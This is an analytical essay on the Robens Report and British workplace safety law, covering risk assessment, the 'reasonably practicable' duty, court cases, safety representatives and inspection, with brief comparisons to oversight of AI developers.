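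HSE's *Management of health and safety at work* (2000), the approved code of practice for the 1999 Regulations, defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm. A risk is the likelihood of that harm, and its extent also depends on how severe the harm would be and how many people it might affect. The solvent presents several hazards. Its vapour can cause headaches and dizziness, the liquid can damage skin, and the rags can catch fire.

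The owner then works out who might be harmed. The operators handle the solvent, and a colleague at the next bench breathes the vapour. A contract cleaner empties the rag bin in the evening. The cleaner is not an employee, but the assessment must also cover people outside the firm whom its work puts at risk.

The next step is to judge how large each risk is with the existing precautions. The only ventilation is a window, which stays shut in winter. The operators get solvent on their hands every day, so skin trouble is fairly likely. A fire is much less likely but could kill someone, so the owner should take both risks seriously.

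The 1999 Regulations list principles for choosing precautions. Employers should avoid a risk if they can, replace something dangerous with something less dangerous, and prefer measures that protect everyone over those that protect one person. The owner might therefore switch to a cleaning fluid that evaporates more slowly, keep it in closed dispensers, put the rags in a lidded metal bin and install an extractor fan. Gloves come last because they protect only one person, who has to remember to wear them. The general duty requires the owner to take precautions only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

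The owner records the findings, tells the staff about the risks and precautions, and trains the operators. Because the assessment also meets the separate rules on hazardous substances, the owner does not have to repeat it. If an operator develops a rash months later, the owner has reason to doubt the assessment and must review it. Adding a second press would also require a review. Before taking on a 17-year-old apprentice, the owner must take particular account of the apprentice's inexperience.

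None of this requires a visit from an inspector, which was a large part of its appeal to the committee. But the person who makes the assessment also pays for the precautions. The safer fluid may take longer to dry, so each wash takes up a few more minutes of press time. An owner who is behind on an order may sincerely decide that the old solvent is not so bad.

### Voluntary codes and deregulation

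The committee admired many industry codes, including those of the Institute of Petroleum, and generally preferred codes to regulations. But it also wanted the new safety authority to formally recognise some of them. Under paragraph 153, an inspector could then take a recognised code into account when ordering a firm to put something right. If a trade association's code on solvents were recognised, for example, a print shop's owner could depart from it but would still have to deal with the danger. If the code were purely voluntary, which is how people often understand self-regulation, the owner could ignore it without consequence. Much depends on whether anyone outside the firm can act when it does too little. The same question arises with the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves.

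Ashton concludes that the committee used "voluntary" to mean flexible rather than optional. This reading is mostly fair, but critics had some grounds for doubt, because the committee admitted in paragraph 143 that codes "cannot be directly enforced" and still wanted officials to try a code before making a regulation.

Deregulation means removing legal duties or weakening their enforcement. A government can cut rules without removing the duties behind them. The committee wanted fewer regulations, but it also wanted to extend the law to millions of unprotected workers, give inspectors new powers and raise the maximum fines. The review of the early 1990s was a deregulation initiative, yet it found very widespread support for the framework of the 1974 Act. It also found safety law "still too voluminous, complicated and fragmented", twenty years after the committee had made the same complaint.

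### Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982 and developed it with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this scheme, each firm writes rules to suit its circumstances, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the checking, and they must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. The state can punish a firm for breaking its own rules.

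Under such a scheme, the print shop's owner would submit rules about solvents for approval, and leaving the lid off the rag bin could be an offence. Under the 1992 Regulations, nobody has to approve the assessment, and it does not become law. Enforced self-regulation is therefore much stricter than the committee's proposal. It also needs far more officials, because they would have to read and understand every firm's rules. Britain had too few inspectors in the 1970s to do this for ordinary firms.

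Cary Coglianese and David Lazer defined management-based regulation in a 2003 article of that name. They classified rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the law intervenes. The law can require a particular technology, limit the harmful result, or, in management-based regulation, require the firm to study its risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this last approach works best where firms differ widely and regulators find results hard to measure. Both conditions apply to solvent vapour in thousands of small workshops.

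By this definition, the duty to assess risks is management-based regulation. The committee's 1972 plan was only partly management-based, because it would have required a written policy but left risk assessment to good management. Descriptions of the British system as management-based therefore fit the law after 1993 better than they fit the report.

### Why critics and admirers talk past each other

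Some of the confusion began with the committee, which in paragraph 15 divided the safety system into "regulation and supervision by the state" and "industrial self-regulation and self-help". This makes it sound as though more of one must mean less of the other, but in paragraph 41 the committee called for improvements in both. Later summaries have tended to follow paragraph 15. OSHwiki's *Regulating occupational health and safety*, for instance, describes the committee as promoting a self-regulating system "in place of" detailed standards enforced by an independent inspectorate. But the committee proposed keeping both inspectors and regulations, though with fewer regulations.

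Critics have mostly argued about motives, objecting that many firms will do little about safety once outside pressure weakens. When the report came out, the *Guardian* thought it placed "too much faith in human nature", a phrase Ashton takes from Sirrs.

Admirers have mostly defended a division of labour in which the law sets the aim, the firm chooses the method and the regulator steps in when the firm fails. Myers, Ashton and their colleagues acknowledge that people now often use "self-regulation" as a euphemism for no regulation, and suggest "regulated self regulation" as a better name. A speaker in the British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system* has a different idea of self-regulation, crediting employers, unions and local authorities with giving it meaning by making policy together in the Health and Safety Commission. Such national cooperation may have little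 effect on how the owner of a print shop handles solvents.

These arguments can all be right. Evidence that careless employers need inspectors does not count against a system that includes them, and someone worried about badly run companies will not be reassured to learn that well-organised ones have few accidents. The disagreement is about how much outside pressure an ordinary firm needs before it will assess its own dangers honestly. The committee took its best examples from firms that seemed to need very little.

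## The general duty and the words "so far as is reasonably practicable"

The committee wanted outside pressure on firms to rest on a broad legal duty. Chapter 5 of the Robens Report proposed that one Act state the basic responsibilities of employers and employees, that regulations set objectives for particular subjects, and that codes of practice describe ways of meeting them. Parliament largely adopted this design in 1974, but it limited the employer's main duties with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of those words determines how much a firm has to spend on safety.

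### Act, regulations and codes

The Act, regulations and codes differ in how easy they are to change. Parliament amends a major Act only occasionally, so the committee wanted the Act to contain nothing likely to need frequent amendment. Ministers can change regulations without a new Act. Codes are easier still to revise, and the committee noted in paragraph 143 that they can go beyond minimum standards.

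The existing law had no central statement of principle, and the committee thought that people therefore looked at particular rules and lost sight of their purpose. In paragraph 129 it proposed that the new Act begin with such a statement. Employers would have to provide a safe working system, including safe premises and equipment, competent staff and adequate supervision. Employees would have to follow safety rules and take due care of themselves and others.

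Some legal experts told the committee that the general duty would only write down the common law, the judge-made law under which injured workers already sued their employers. The committee replied that few laymen knew the common law. Its better reason, in paragraphs 130 and 131, was that the duty would apply whether or not a regulation covered the danger. An inspector who found a dangerously untidy building site would no longer need a regulation about untidiness to act.

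The middle layer would often be missing, because the committee preferred codes to regulations. The committee admitted in paragraph 135 that this would take much of the detail of safety law out of Parliament's control, but thought it inevitable because Parliament did not have time to debate most safety provisions anyway.

### The Alkali Acts as a model

The committee's main precedent for combining a broad duty with precise guidance was the "best practicable means" test in the Alkali Acts, which governed chemical fumes. The chief alkali inspector discussed the technical possibilities with everyone concerned before publishing the standards that would normally satisfy the test. The law could therefore stay the same for decades while the standards changed with the technology.

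The committee wrote in paragraph 139 that this approach had worked well, but it gave no figures for emissions. The precedent also came from a limited set of processes, which one chief inspector could discuss with the firms involved. A duty on every employer would need guidance on far more kinds of work.

Parliament used the phrase "best practicable means" in section 5 of the 1974 Act, which dealt with harmful emissions. Emissions later moved into environmental law, and the repeal of section 5 took effect in England and Wales in 1996. For the safety of people, Parliament chose different wording. Section 5 concerned the means a works used, whereas the general duty requires the employer to ensure a result, so far as is reasonably practicable.

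### Whom the duties protect

Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of their employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. The section lists matters included in this duty, much as the committee had. It covers safe plant and systems of work, safe handling of substances, safe premises, and the information, training and supervision that employees need. The list does not limit the duty, which also applies to dangers that are not on it.

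Paragraph 129 of the committee's report did not limit the employer's duty to what was practicable. Without such a limit, a duty to "ensure" safety would make an employer guilty of a crime whenever someone was hurt, however careful the employer had been.

Section 3 requires employers to conduct their undertakings so that people outside the firm who may be affected are not exposed to risks, again so far as is reasonably practicable. This filled the gap that Aberfan had exposed, because the National Coal Board would have owed the schoolchildren a duty under it. The section originally imposed duties on all self-employed people as well, but since 2015 it has done so only for those whose work falls within descriptions set by regulations.

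Section 6 covers designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers of things that people use at work. They must make an article safe by design, so far as is reasonably practicable, test it as necessary, and give customers adequate information about using it safely. If they later learn of a serious risk, they must take reasonably practicable steps to tell their customers. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks and, where reasonably practicable, remove or reduce them. Makers and suppliers of substances have similar duties, so a firm that sells solvent to a print shop must explain the hazards of the vapour.

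Section 6 has two limits of its own. It excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and it lets a supplier pass some responsibility to a customer who promises in writing to take specified precautions. Both limits make sense because manufacturers cannot watch how every buyer uses a machine, but the duty to do research stops them from staying ignorant on purpose.

### Codes and the burden of proof

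Section 16 of the 1974 Act lets HSE approve codes of practice, whether HSE or someone else wrote them. HSE must first consult other bodies and get a minister's consent. It can revise its own codes and approve revisions to others by the same procedure. Ministers can also keep the law up to date under section 15 by making regulations that refer to a document as revised from time to time, so that the legal requirement changes when the publisher revises the document.

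Under section 17, breaking an approved code is not an offence in itself. But suppose a code recommends a lidded metal bin for solvent rags, and a print shop's owner is prosecuted after using an open one. If the recommendation is relevant to something the prosecution has to prove, the court must treat that point as proved unless the owner satisfies it that he or she met the legal requirement in some other way. An owner who sent the rags away in sealed bags after every wash might succeed, but one who did nothing would probably be convicted.

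Parliament put the burden of proof on the defendant in a criminal trial. This went further than the Robens Report, which proposed only that inspectors and tribunals take approved codes into account.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act shifts part of the burden of proof for the general duty to the employer. If a firm is charged with failing to do something so far as was reasonably practicable, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The employer has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, whereas the prosecution normally has to prove every part of its case beyond reasonable doubt.

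In February 1975 an MP, Trevor Skeet, asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. Hansard records that the minister, Harold Walker, refused, arguing that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable because their duty required it. This is a good reason, since the employer knows the work, the alternatives and their costs. An employer who never considered them has already failed at what the committee meant by self-regulation.

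### Gross disproportion

The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" predates the Act. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision in a civil claim over a miner's death. The court held that the phrase was narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion between them". HSE quotes the judgment in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, and treats ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as meaning the same as "so far as is reasonably practicable".

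The *Edwards* test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because a firm must take a precaution even when it costs more than it is worth, unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

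Where the line falls between these extremes is much less clear. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count, and that it has no formula of its own. Its nuclear specialists start from figures that HSE gave to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, they would expect a firm to spend up to three times the value of the benefit. For risks to the public, the multiple is two where the risk is low and ten where it is high.

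Elliott and Appleby stress in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that the Act's duties carry criminal rather than civil penalties. This is a reason for some caution about relying on *Edwards*, a compensation case decided 25 years before the Act. Still, British governments have relied on its test to explain the Act, and HSE applies it every day.

For most hazards, HSE compares a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, without anyone weighing the risk against the cost. Good practice means standards that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and others. A firm that wants to do something different must show that its own method controls the risk at least as well. HSE weighs the risk against the cost only in complex or novel cases, and even then it does not decide on a cost-benefit analysis alone.

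The committee had hoped that codes would lead firms to "progressively higher standards", but the legal duty requires less than that. HSE tells its staff that a precaution does not become reasonably practicable just because a few employers have adopted it, and that a firm which has gone further than the law requires may reduce its precautions to the required level. The requirement rises when precautions get cheaper or a hazard turns out to be worse than people thought.

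### A worked example

In a hypothetical workshop with 20 workers, each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. This is dangerous work, since HSE puts the average for British workers at less than 1 in 100,000. A new guarding system would halve the risk and last for ten years.

1. The system reduces each worker's yearly risk by 1 in 20,000.
2. For 20 workers over ten years, this prevents 0.01 deaths (20 × 10 ÷ 20,000).
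3. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, preventing 0.01 deaths is worth £20,000.
4. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the limit is £60,000.

The firm must therefore install the system if it costs £50,000, even though that is two and a half times the value of the benefit, but need not if it costs £500,000.

HSE's own figure is now slightly higher than £2 million. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is financial. With this figure, the benefit is £22,640 and the limit is £67,920, so both answers stay the same. Analysts would normally also discount benefits in later years. At HSE's effective rate of 1.5 per cent a year, this lowers the limit to about £64,000, which also changes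 neither answer.

Other assumptions matter more. The table uses HSE's current figure without discounting, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of the benefit | Spending limit | Must the firm spend £50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £22,640 | £67,920 | Yes |
| The limit is twice the benefit | £22,640 | £45,280 | No |
| The original risk was 1 in 20,000 | £11,320 | £33,960 | No |
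| The system also prevents one injury causing a week or more off work | £68,240 | £204,720 | Yes |

The third row is the most troubling, because the firm usually makes the first estimate of the risk. Even at 1 in 10,000, a workshop of this size would expect one death in 500 years, so it could never tell from its own accident record whether the true risk was half that. It would have to rely on data from the whole industry. Where no such data exist, as with many risks from advanced AI, the calculation is even harder.

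HSE's figures also show why the duty must be legal. On average a fatal injury costs the employer £111,200, about 5 per cent of its total cost. Preventing 0.01 deaths therefore saves this employer about £1,100, while the law may require it to spend more than £60,000. An employer who considered only the firm's own costs would do very little, and Neil Kinnock made much the same complaint in 1973.

### How the courts have read the duty

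The courts have generally made it easy to show that a risk existed, and have left the employer to argue about what was practicable. In an important early case, HSE prosecuted the Science Museum in London under section 3 over cooling towers that could have spread legionnaires' disease. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove actual danger to the public. XpertHR's *R v The Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* reports that in 1993 the Court of Appeal took "risk" to mean the possibility of danger, and thought the narrower meaning would result in "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. The decision suits a law intended to prevent harm, because inspectors can act before anyone falls ill.

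Under *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a firm that hires a contractor to do dangerous work keeps its own duty under section 3. A contractor's employee was repairing a tank at Octel's chemical plant when solvent vapour caught fire and burned him badly. Octel argued that an independent contractor had control of the job. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that having the plant repaired was part of Octel's own undertaking. Octel therefore had to show that it had taken reasonably practicable steps to protect the contractor's workers, including in its arrangements for how they would do the job.

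The most important decision on proof is *R v Chargot* (2008). Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site in January 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. CMS's *R v Chargot* notes that nobody saw the accident or established its precise cause, although investigators found various shortcomings. As Horlock and Snarr explain in *Proving it in reverse*, the question was whether the prosecution had to identify particular acts or omissions, or only had to prove a risk of injury.

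The House of Lords decided that the prosecution needed to prove only that there was a risk. The employer then had to show that it had done what was reasonably practicable, according to the *WLR Daily* report of the case. The defendants had also relied on the presumption of innocence, but the Lords considered the burden in section 40 proportionate, according to Casemine's summary of *Chargot*. The ruling was hard on employers, who may have to defend their whole way of working without knowing what went wrong. The alternative would have been worse for safety, because firms would be hardest to convict when an accident left no witnesses.

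In another 2008 case, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster after a three-year-old pupil fell from playground steps and later died. New Law Journal's *R v Porter* (2008) gives the principle that a risk counts only if it is real and not "fanciful or hypothetical". The court offered no general test for distinguishing real risks from fanciful or hypothetical ones and left juries to weigh the circumstances.

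The European Commission challenged the words "reasonably practicable". The 1989 Framework Directive gave employers a duty to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, with no such limit. The Commission argued that Britain was excusing employers when safety cost too much, although the directive's preamble opposed subordinating safety to purely economic considerations. Britain replied that its defence was narrow, because an employer had to show that the cost of a precaution was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the courts ignored the employer's own financial position.

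Britain won on limited grounds in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). The European Court of Justice held that the directive did not require employers to be liable for accidents that were not their fault. On the extent of the duty to prevent harm, it found that the Commission had not met its burden of proof, because it had not explained clearly enough what the duty required beyond the British version.

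HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) presented the judgment as upholding a key element of British law. That was true of the result, but the court did not find that weighing cost against safety was the right approach. Angus Stewart, in *The Oracle has spoken* (2007), complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity", and Brent McDonald, in *Being reasonable*, warned that the opinion of the court's Advocate General might keep the question open.

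### Whether the duty is too vague

The main objection to the general duty is that it gives too little guidance. A firm may not know whether it has done enough until a jury decides, and an inspector may find it hard to show a breach. The committee heard repeatedly that imprecise law creates uncertainty, but in paragraph 130 it rejected the argument that a general statement would be too vague to be useful.

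Approved codes of practice were meant to show firms what the general duty requires. A code can set out how the owner of a print shop should handle solvent rags as plainly as a regulation would, while leaving the owner free to use a better method. Codes do not remove all uncertainty, because section 17 penalises firms that ignore a code but does not expressly protect those that follow one. However, HSE treats recognised good practice as satisfying the law, so an inspector is unlikely to take action against a firm that properly follows a relevant code.

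The more firms depend on codes, however, the closer the system comes to the detailed rules it replaced. A small employer with no safety specialist will probably follow the code line by line, since proving that another method is as good takes time and expertise. Large firms get most of the benefit from the flexibility. Even so, HSE can update a code much faster than regulations could be updated under the old system, and the general duty still covers dangers that the code leaves out.

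The burden of proof does more than codes to make the duty enforceable. After *Chargot*, prosecutors do not have to reconstruct an accident or find the specific rule the firm broke. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008) adds that prosecutors must do more than assert that a state of affairs existed, and that the overriding test is whether defendants have had fair notice of the claim against them. The fair notice requirement protects defendants in court, but it does not help a manager who wants to know beforehand which precautions to take.

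Prosecutors still find detailed standards useful. A 2009 Court of Appeal judgment, published by the National Archives, concerns a death involving remotely operated gates. The prosecution relied on the fact of the death but also tried to prove breaches of regulations, British Standards and codes of practice. A jury may well find it easier to convict a firm that ignored a published standard than one that failed to think of a precaution. Inspectors, who can order improvements without going to court, have a similar reason to want a standard they can cite.

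Both answers work best for familiar hazards. When a technology is new, there may be no code or good practice to follow, and HSE tells its staff in guidance to compare the risk and the cost from first principles. The firm usually knows far more about both than the inspector does. The burden of proof still applies if the case reaches court, but someone outside the firm first has to notice the risk, and with an unfamiliar technology that may not happen until people have been hurt.

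## The shared interest of employers and workers

The committee wanted workers to take part in self-regulation and expected managers to welcome their involvement, because both wanted safe workplaces. Paragraph 66 of the Robens Report describes "a greater natural identity of interest between 'the two sides'" on safety than on most other matters. The committee inferred that employers and workers had nothing legitimate to bargain over on safety, and that they should instead discuss problems, inspect the workplace together and work out solutions.

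The committee's stated premise is much too weak to support this inference. Employers and workers could agree more about safety than about wages and still have plenty to bargain over.

### What the two sides share

An identity of interest could mean that employers and workers both lose from accidents, that they lose equally, or that they would choose the same precautions. Only the claim that both lose is plainly true. An injured worker suffers pain and may lose earnings, and the employer loses output and an experienced employee. Codrington, who criticised the committee's argument at length, accepted that nobody wants workers to be hurt.

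Employers bear a much smaller share of the losses than workers do. HSE put the 2022/23 cost of workplace injuries and new cases of work-related illness at £21.6 billion. According to Mondaq's *HSE statistics work-related injury and ill-health for 2024*, individuals bore £12.6 billion of this and the government £4.9 billion, which leaves about £4.1 billion, or 19 per cent, for employers. The total includes a money value for pain, grief and loss of life. Any such value is debatable, but workers and their families bear these losses.

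Because the losses are unequal, the two sides may want different precautions. Suppose a guard would slow a machine and cost the firm £5,000 a year in lost output. Without it, the machine seriously injures someone's hand once in 20 years. Each injury costs the employer £20,000 and the worker the equivalent of £180,000, so on average the guard saves the employer £1,000 a year and the workers £9,000. The guard is worth having because it prevents £10,000 of harm a year for £5,000, but it leaves the firm £4,000 a year worse off. Both sides would be sorry about an injury, but the workers would choose the guard and an employer who looked only at the accounts would not.

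The general duty would require this guard, because its cost is less than the benefit, and so not grossly disproportionate to it. But somebody has to raise the matter, and the employer has little financial reason to do so. Workers on piece rates may not raise it either, since the guard would also cut their pay. Both sides then share an interest in running the machine without the guard.

Codrington was puzzled that the committee stressed the cost of accidents to a firm but left out the cost of precautions. He cites deep coal mines as a place where the committee's argument for a shared interest works well. A fire or flood underground can destroy the mine as well as kill the miners, so the owner has its own strong reason to prevent one. The argument is weakest for accidents that injure one person and leave the machine running. Kinnersly, whom Sirrs quotes, called the supposed identity of interest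 "a dangerous myth". That is fair if identity of interest means that both sides would choose the same precautions.

Good evidence supports the committee's more modest claim that employers and workers have more in common on safety than on other issues. Leopold and Beaumont (1983), in *Health, safety and industrial relations*, interviewed 229 members of safety committees at 51 British manufacturing plants. On safety at work, 60 per cent of the union side and 66 per cent of managers thought the aims of unions and management were completely the same. On wages, only 4 per cent of the union side and 7 per cent of managers thought so. Of the union members, 68 per cent said there had been no industrial action over safety in the previous two years.

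These people had all joined a committee meant to foster cooperation, so they were probably more optimistic than most. Some managers also preferred to make decisions about large sums of money outside the committee, and those are the decisions on which the two sides' interests are most likely to differ.

### Voluntary safety committees

If employers and workers had wanted the same precautions, firms should have needed little pressure to set up joint safety committees. The government had encouraged these committees since 1927, and for a long time most unions also preferred them to remain voluntary. An MP's bill to create a legal right to safety delegates and committees failed in 1954.

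In 1964, when committees were in decline at the largest firms, the TUC voted to seek a law making them compulsory. Codrington records that the motion came from the foundry workers' union and passed against the advice of the TUC's leadership. The vote was probably influenced by both the poor record of voluntary effort and the growing power of shop stewards, who represented union members on the factory floor. Employers replied that a legal requirement would undermine the voluntary work already under way. According to Sirrs, the Ministry of Labour thought industry's commitment was "open to serious doubt", and it threatened legislation in July 1966.

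The number of committees then rose by 63 per cent, from 5,826 to 9,487 in 1969. Sirrs gives the increase as 69 per cent, based on a 1969 total of 9,847, but paragraph 61 of the Robens Report, which Sirrs cites, gives 9,487, so two digits were apparently transposed. By 1969 the committees covered nearly 70 per cent of the workforce in factories with more than 50 employees. Employers who set up committees only after the threat may have delayed because they thought committees were useless, not because they cared little about safety.

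### Why the committee proposed only a duty to consult

A government bill of 1970 would have let recognised unions, meaning those an employer negotiates with, appoint safety representatives in any factory with ten or more workers. In factories with more than 100, the representatives could have required the employer to form a safety committee. Nobody opposed the bill, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election.

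The TUC asked the Robens committee to recommend similar legal obligations, and many other organisations agreed. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) argued that joint committees succeed only when both sides want to work together, and that no law can make them want to.

The committee partly accepted the CBI's argument about safety committees but doubted that it applied equally to safety representatives. A representative can inspect a workplace and talk to government inspectors even if managers have doubts about having one. The committee also had a successful example in coal mining, where miners had had a legal right to appoint their own inspectors since 1872. These inspectors made more than 5,500 inspections in 1970. In paragraph 65 the committee said it was "in no doubt" that representatives mattered more than committees.

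It is therefore surprising that the committee did not recommend a right to appoint them. It reasoned in paragraph 69 that a uniform requirement might be too rigid for such varied workplaces, and too narrow because some firms involved their workers in other ways, such as safety meetings for everyone in a unit. The committee instead proposed a general duty on every employer to consult employees or their representatives, with a code of practice describing model arrangements.

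The committee conceded in paragraph 71 that this duty could not be strictly enforced, because inadequate consultation is hard to prove. It hoped that workers and inspectors could use the duty to put pressure on employers, and it was willing to let inspectors issue formal notices as a last resort. This would be enough if, as the committee claimed in paragraph 65, no responsible employer would ignore a genuine problem that a representative had found. But the employer in the example of the guard could consult everyone, agree that the danger was real, and still refuse to slow the machine. An important advantage of the proposal over the TUC's was that it would have covered workers without a union.

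### The 1977 Regulations

Parliament went further than the committee. As passed, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* allowed ministers to provide for safety representatives appointed by recognised unions and for others elected by employees. Employers had to consult them. According to the later text of the 1974 Act, another Act repealed the provision for elected representatives in 1975, so only recognised unions could appoint safety representatives.

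*The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* gave the union representatives their powers from 1 October 1978. They can investigate hazards, accidents and complaints from the employees they represent. They can inspect the workplace every three months after giving written notice, and sooner if the work changes substantially or there is a notifiable accident. The employer must let them talk to employees in private during an inspection. They can copy safety documents the employer must keep by law, and they represent employees in discussions with government inspectors. They get paid time off for this work and for training, and can complain to a tribunal if the employer refuses it.

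If two representatives ask in writing for a safety committee, the employer must set one up within three months. Since 1993 employers have also had to consult representatives in good time about matters such as the safety effects of new technology.

None of these powers allows a representative to order a precaution or stop a job. The employer still makes those decisions, and can withhold information if releasing it would seriously damage the business for reasons unconnected with safety. The Regulations impose no duty on representatives to use their powers, so a representative who misses a hazard has not broken the Regulations.

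Barrett and James (1981), in *How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?*, suggest that the role the Regulations gave unions may owe more to the government's policy of extending collective bargaining than to the committee's wish to involve the whole workplace. If so, the government used a law based on the Robens Report to strengthen the bargaining that the report had considered out of place.

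Codrington studied how representatives used their rights in the early 1980s, through 112 interviews in the Scottish coalfields and a smaller survey of construction sites. Their use of these rights depended largely on individual initiative and the support of a large union. Representatives adapted their role to what they thought managers cared about, and relied on the law and state inspectors to get results. Even cooperative representatives therefore seem to have needed outside pressure they could point to.

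### Whether representatives reduce injuries

Sixty-eight per cent of the managers Leopold and Beaumont interviewed agreed that union involvement had lowered the injury rate at their plant, but the statistical evidence is less clear.

The most influential study is *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, by Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995). They used a 1990 government survey that recorded injuries and safety arrangements at 432 private manufacturing plants. They sorted the plants into eight types of arrangement and adjusted for size, industry, region and the make-up of the workforce. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management dealt with safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee.

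British officials cited this study as proof that union representatives and joint committees halve injuries. But the study also estimated 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000 at plants where unions chose none of the committee's members, so it was poor evidence that unions caused the reduction.

Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, could not reproduce the result. They used an almost identical sample from the same survey, but the estimated injury rate under management alone fell by half and most of the benefit of committees disappeared. They attributed this to the use of more than 40 variables on so few plants, which left some categories with only a handful of cases. They then grouped all forms of joint arrangement together and repeated the analysis on a 1998 survey. The table gives estimated injuries per 1,000 employees.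 The 1998 rates are higher throughout because that survey used a broader definition of injury.

| Analysis | Plants | Management alone | Joint arrangements | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, 1990 data, all committee members chosen by unions | 432 | 10.6 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Nichols and colleagues, same comparison | 436 | 5.1 | 4.5 | No |
| 1990 data, all joint arrangements | 436 | 3.4 | 2.9 | Narrowly missed |
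| 1998 data, all joint arrangements | 288 | 16.3 | 15.6 | No |
| 1998 data, adjusted for selection | 288 | 36 | 26 | Yes |

The adjustment in the last row allows for the possibility that dangerous workplaces are more likely to have unions and committees. In *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, Litwin (2000) found that unions tend to organise in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. A simple comparison of workplaces with and without committees would therefore make committees look less useful than they are. Nichols and colleagues corrected for this by using pay, among other things, to predict which plants would have joint arrangements. The correction assumes that pay is not otherwise related to injuries, which is doubtful because better-paid jobs may also be safer.

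Other researchers who used the 1998 survey got mixed results. One analysis found more reported injuries and illness where there were joint arrangements, though better reporting could explain that. In 2004 Nichols and colleagues concluded only that firms should not leave safety to management alone. Three years later, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran reanalysed the original data with better methods and reached a firmer view. In *Trade Unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (2007), they concluded that plants with representatives, or with union input into their committees, did better than plants without. Worker representation therefore probably reduces injuries, but the claim that it halves them is not credible. The TUC still cites the 1995 study in *The Union Effect*.

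### Falling union membership

The 1977 Regulations took effect just before British union membership peaked at 13.2 million in 1979. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026), unions had 6.7 million members in 2023–24. The share of employees in a union fell from 32.4 per cent in 1995 to 22.4 per cent in 2025, and in the private sector it is now 12.1 per cent.

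Representatives' rights depend on whether the employer recognises a union. Membership figures do not show this directly, so the proportion of employees who say a union agreement affects their pay and conditions is a better guide. In 2025 this was 58.7 per cent in the public sector but only 13.3 per cent in the private sector. Among employees in workplaces with fewer than 50 staff, 31.9 per cent had a union present, compared with 65.4 per cent in larger workplaces. The strongest rights are therefore now rarest in small private firms, which are also the least likely to employ a safety specialist.

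Unions lost influence over national policy too. John Rimington, who ran HSE from 1983 to 1995, said in an interview for *The Changing Legitimacy of Health and Safety, 1960-2015* that union participation in government was fashionable in 1972 but no longer so in 1992.

The government partly filled the gap in the workplace with the Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996, which cover employees without a union representative. HSE lists the functions of their elected representatives separately from those of union-appointed ones. But an employer can also comply by consulting each employee individually, which is close to the general duty that the committee proposed in 1972. Nichols and colleagues expected individual consultation to do little to reduce injury rates because it happens largely on management's terms, but they had no data to test this.

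## Inspectors, notices and prosecution

When an employer consults workers but refuses to act on their concerns, someone outside the firm needs the power to overrule the employer. In Britain that is mainly the inspector. The committee wanted inspectors to start with advice, issue formal orders where advice failed, and prosecute only the worst offenders, who would face much heavier fines.

### Enforcement in 1970

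Factory inspectors made some 300,000 visits in 1970 and told the committee that nearly every visit revealed several breaches of the law, but they prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences. The average fine was £40, less than £1,000 in today's money. Even if every prosecution had succeeded, the fines would have totalled under £120,000, or less than 40p per visit, which gave employers little financial reason to buy machine guards.

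Even at full authorised strength, the Factory Inspectorate was making about 420 visits per inspector a year, or roughly two every working day. This workload is consistent with the committee's finding, in paragraph 218 of the Robens Report, that routine visits were "brief, superficial and usually unproductive".

### Why advice came first

The committee thought there were far too many workplaces to police. Paragraph 208 quotes the chief inspector of factories, who wrote in his report for 1969 that putting an inspector in every works was as unthinkable as making every fifth car a police car. He expected better compliance if inspectors persuaded occupiers that a precaution was good practice.

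His comparison shows that constant supervision is impossible, but it does not show that punishment is useless. Many drivers keep to the speed limit partly because they might be fined, even though they see few police cars. Prosecuting a small share of offenders can deter others if the penalty is large enough, but penalties in 1970 were too small. The argument also depends on there being a great many workplaces, so it is weak when applied to frontier AI, where a government could station evaluators at every major developer.

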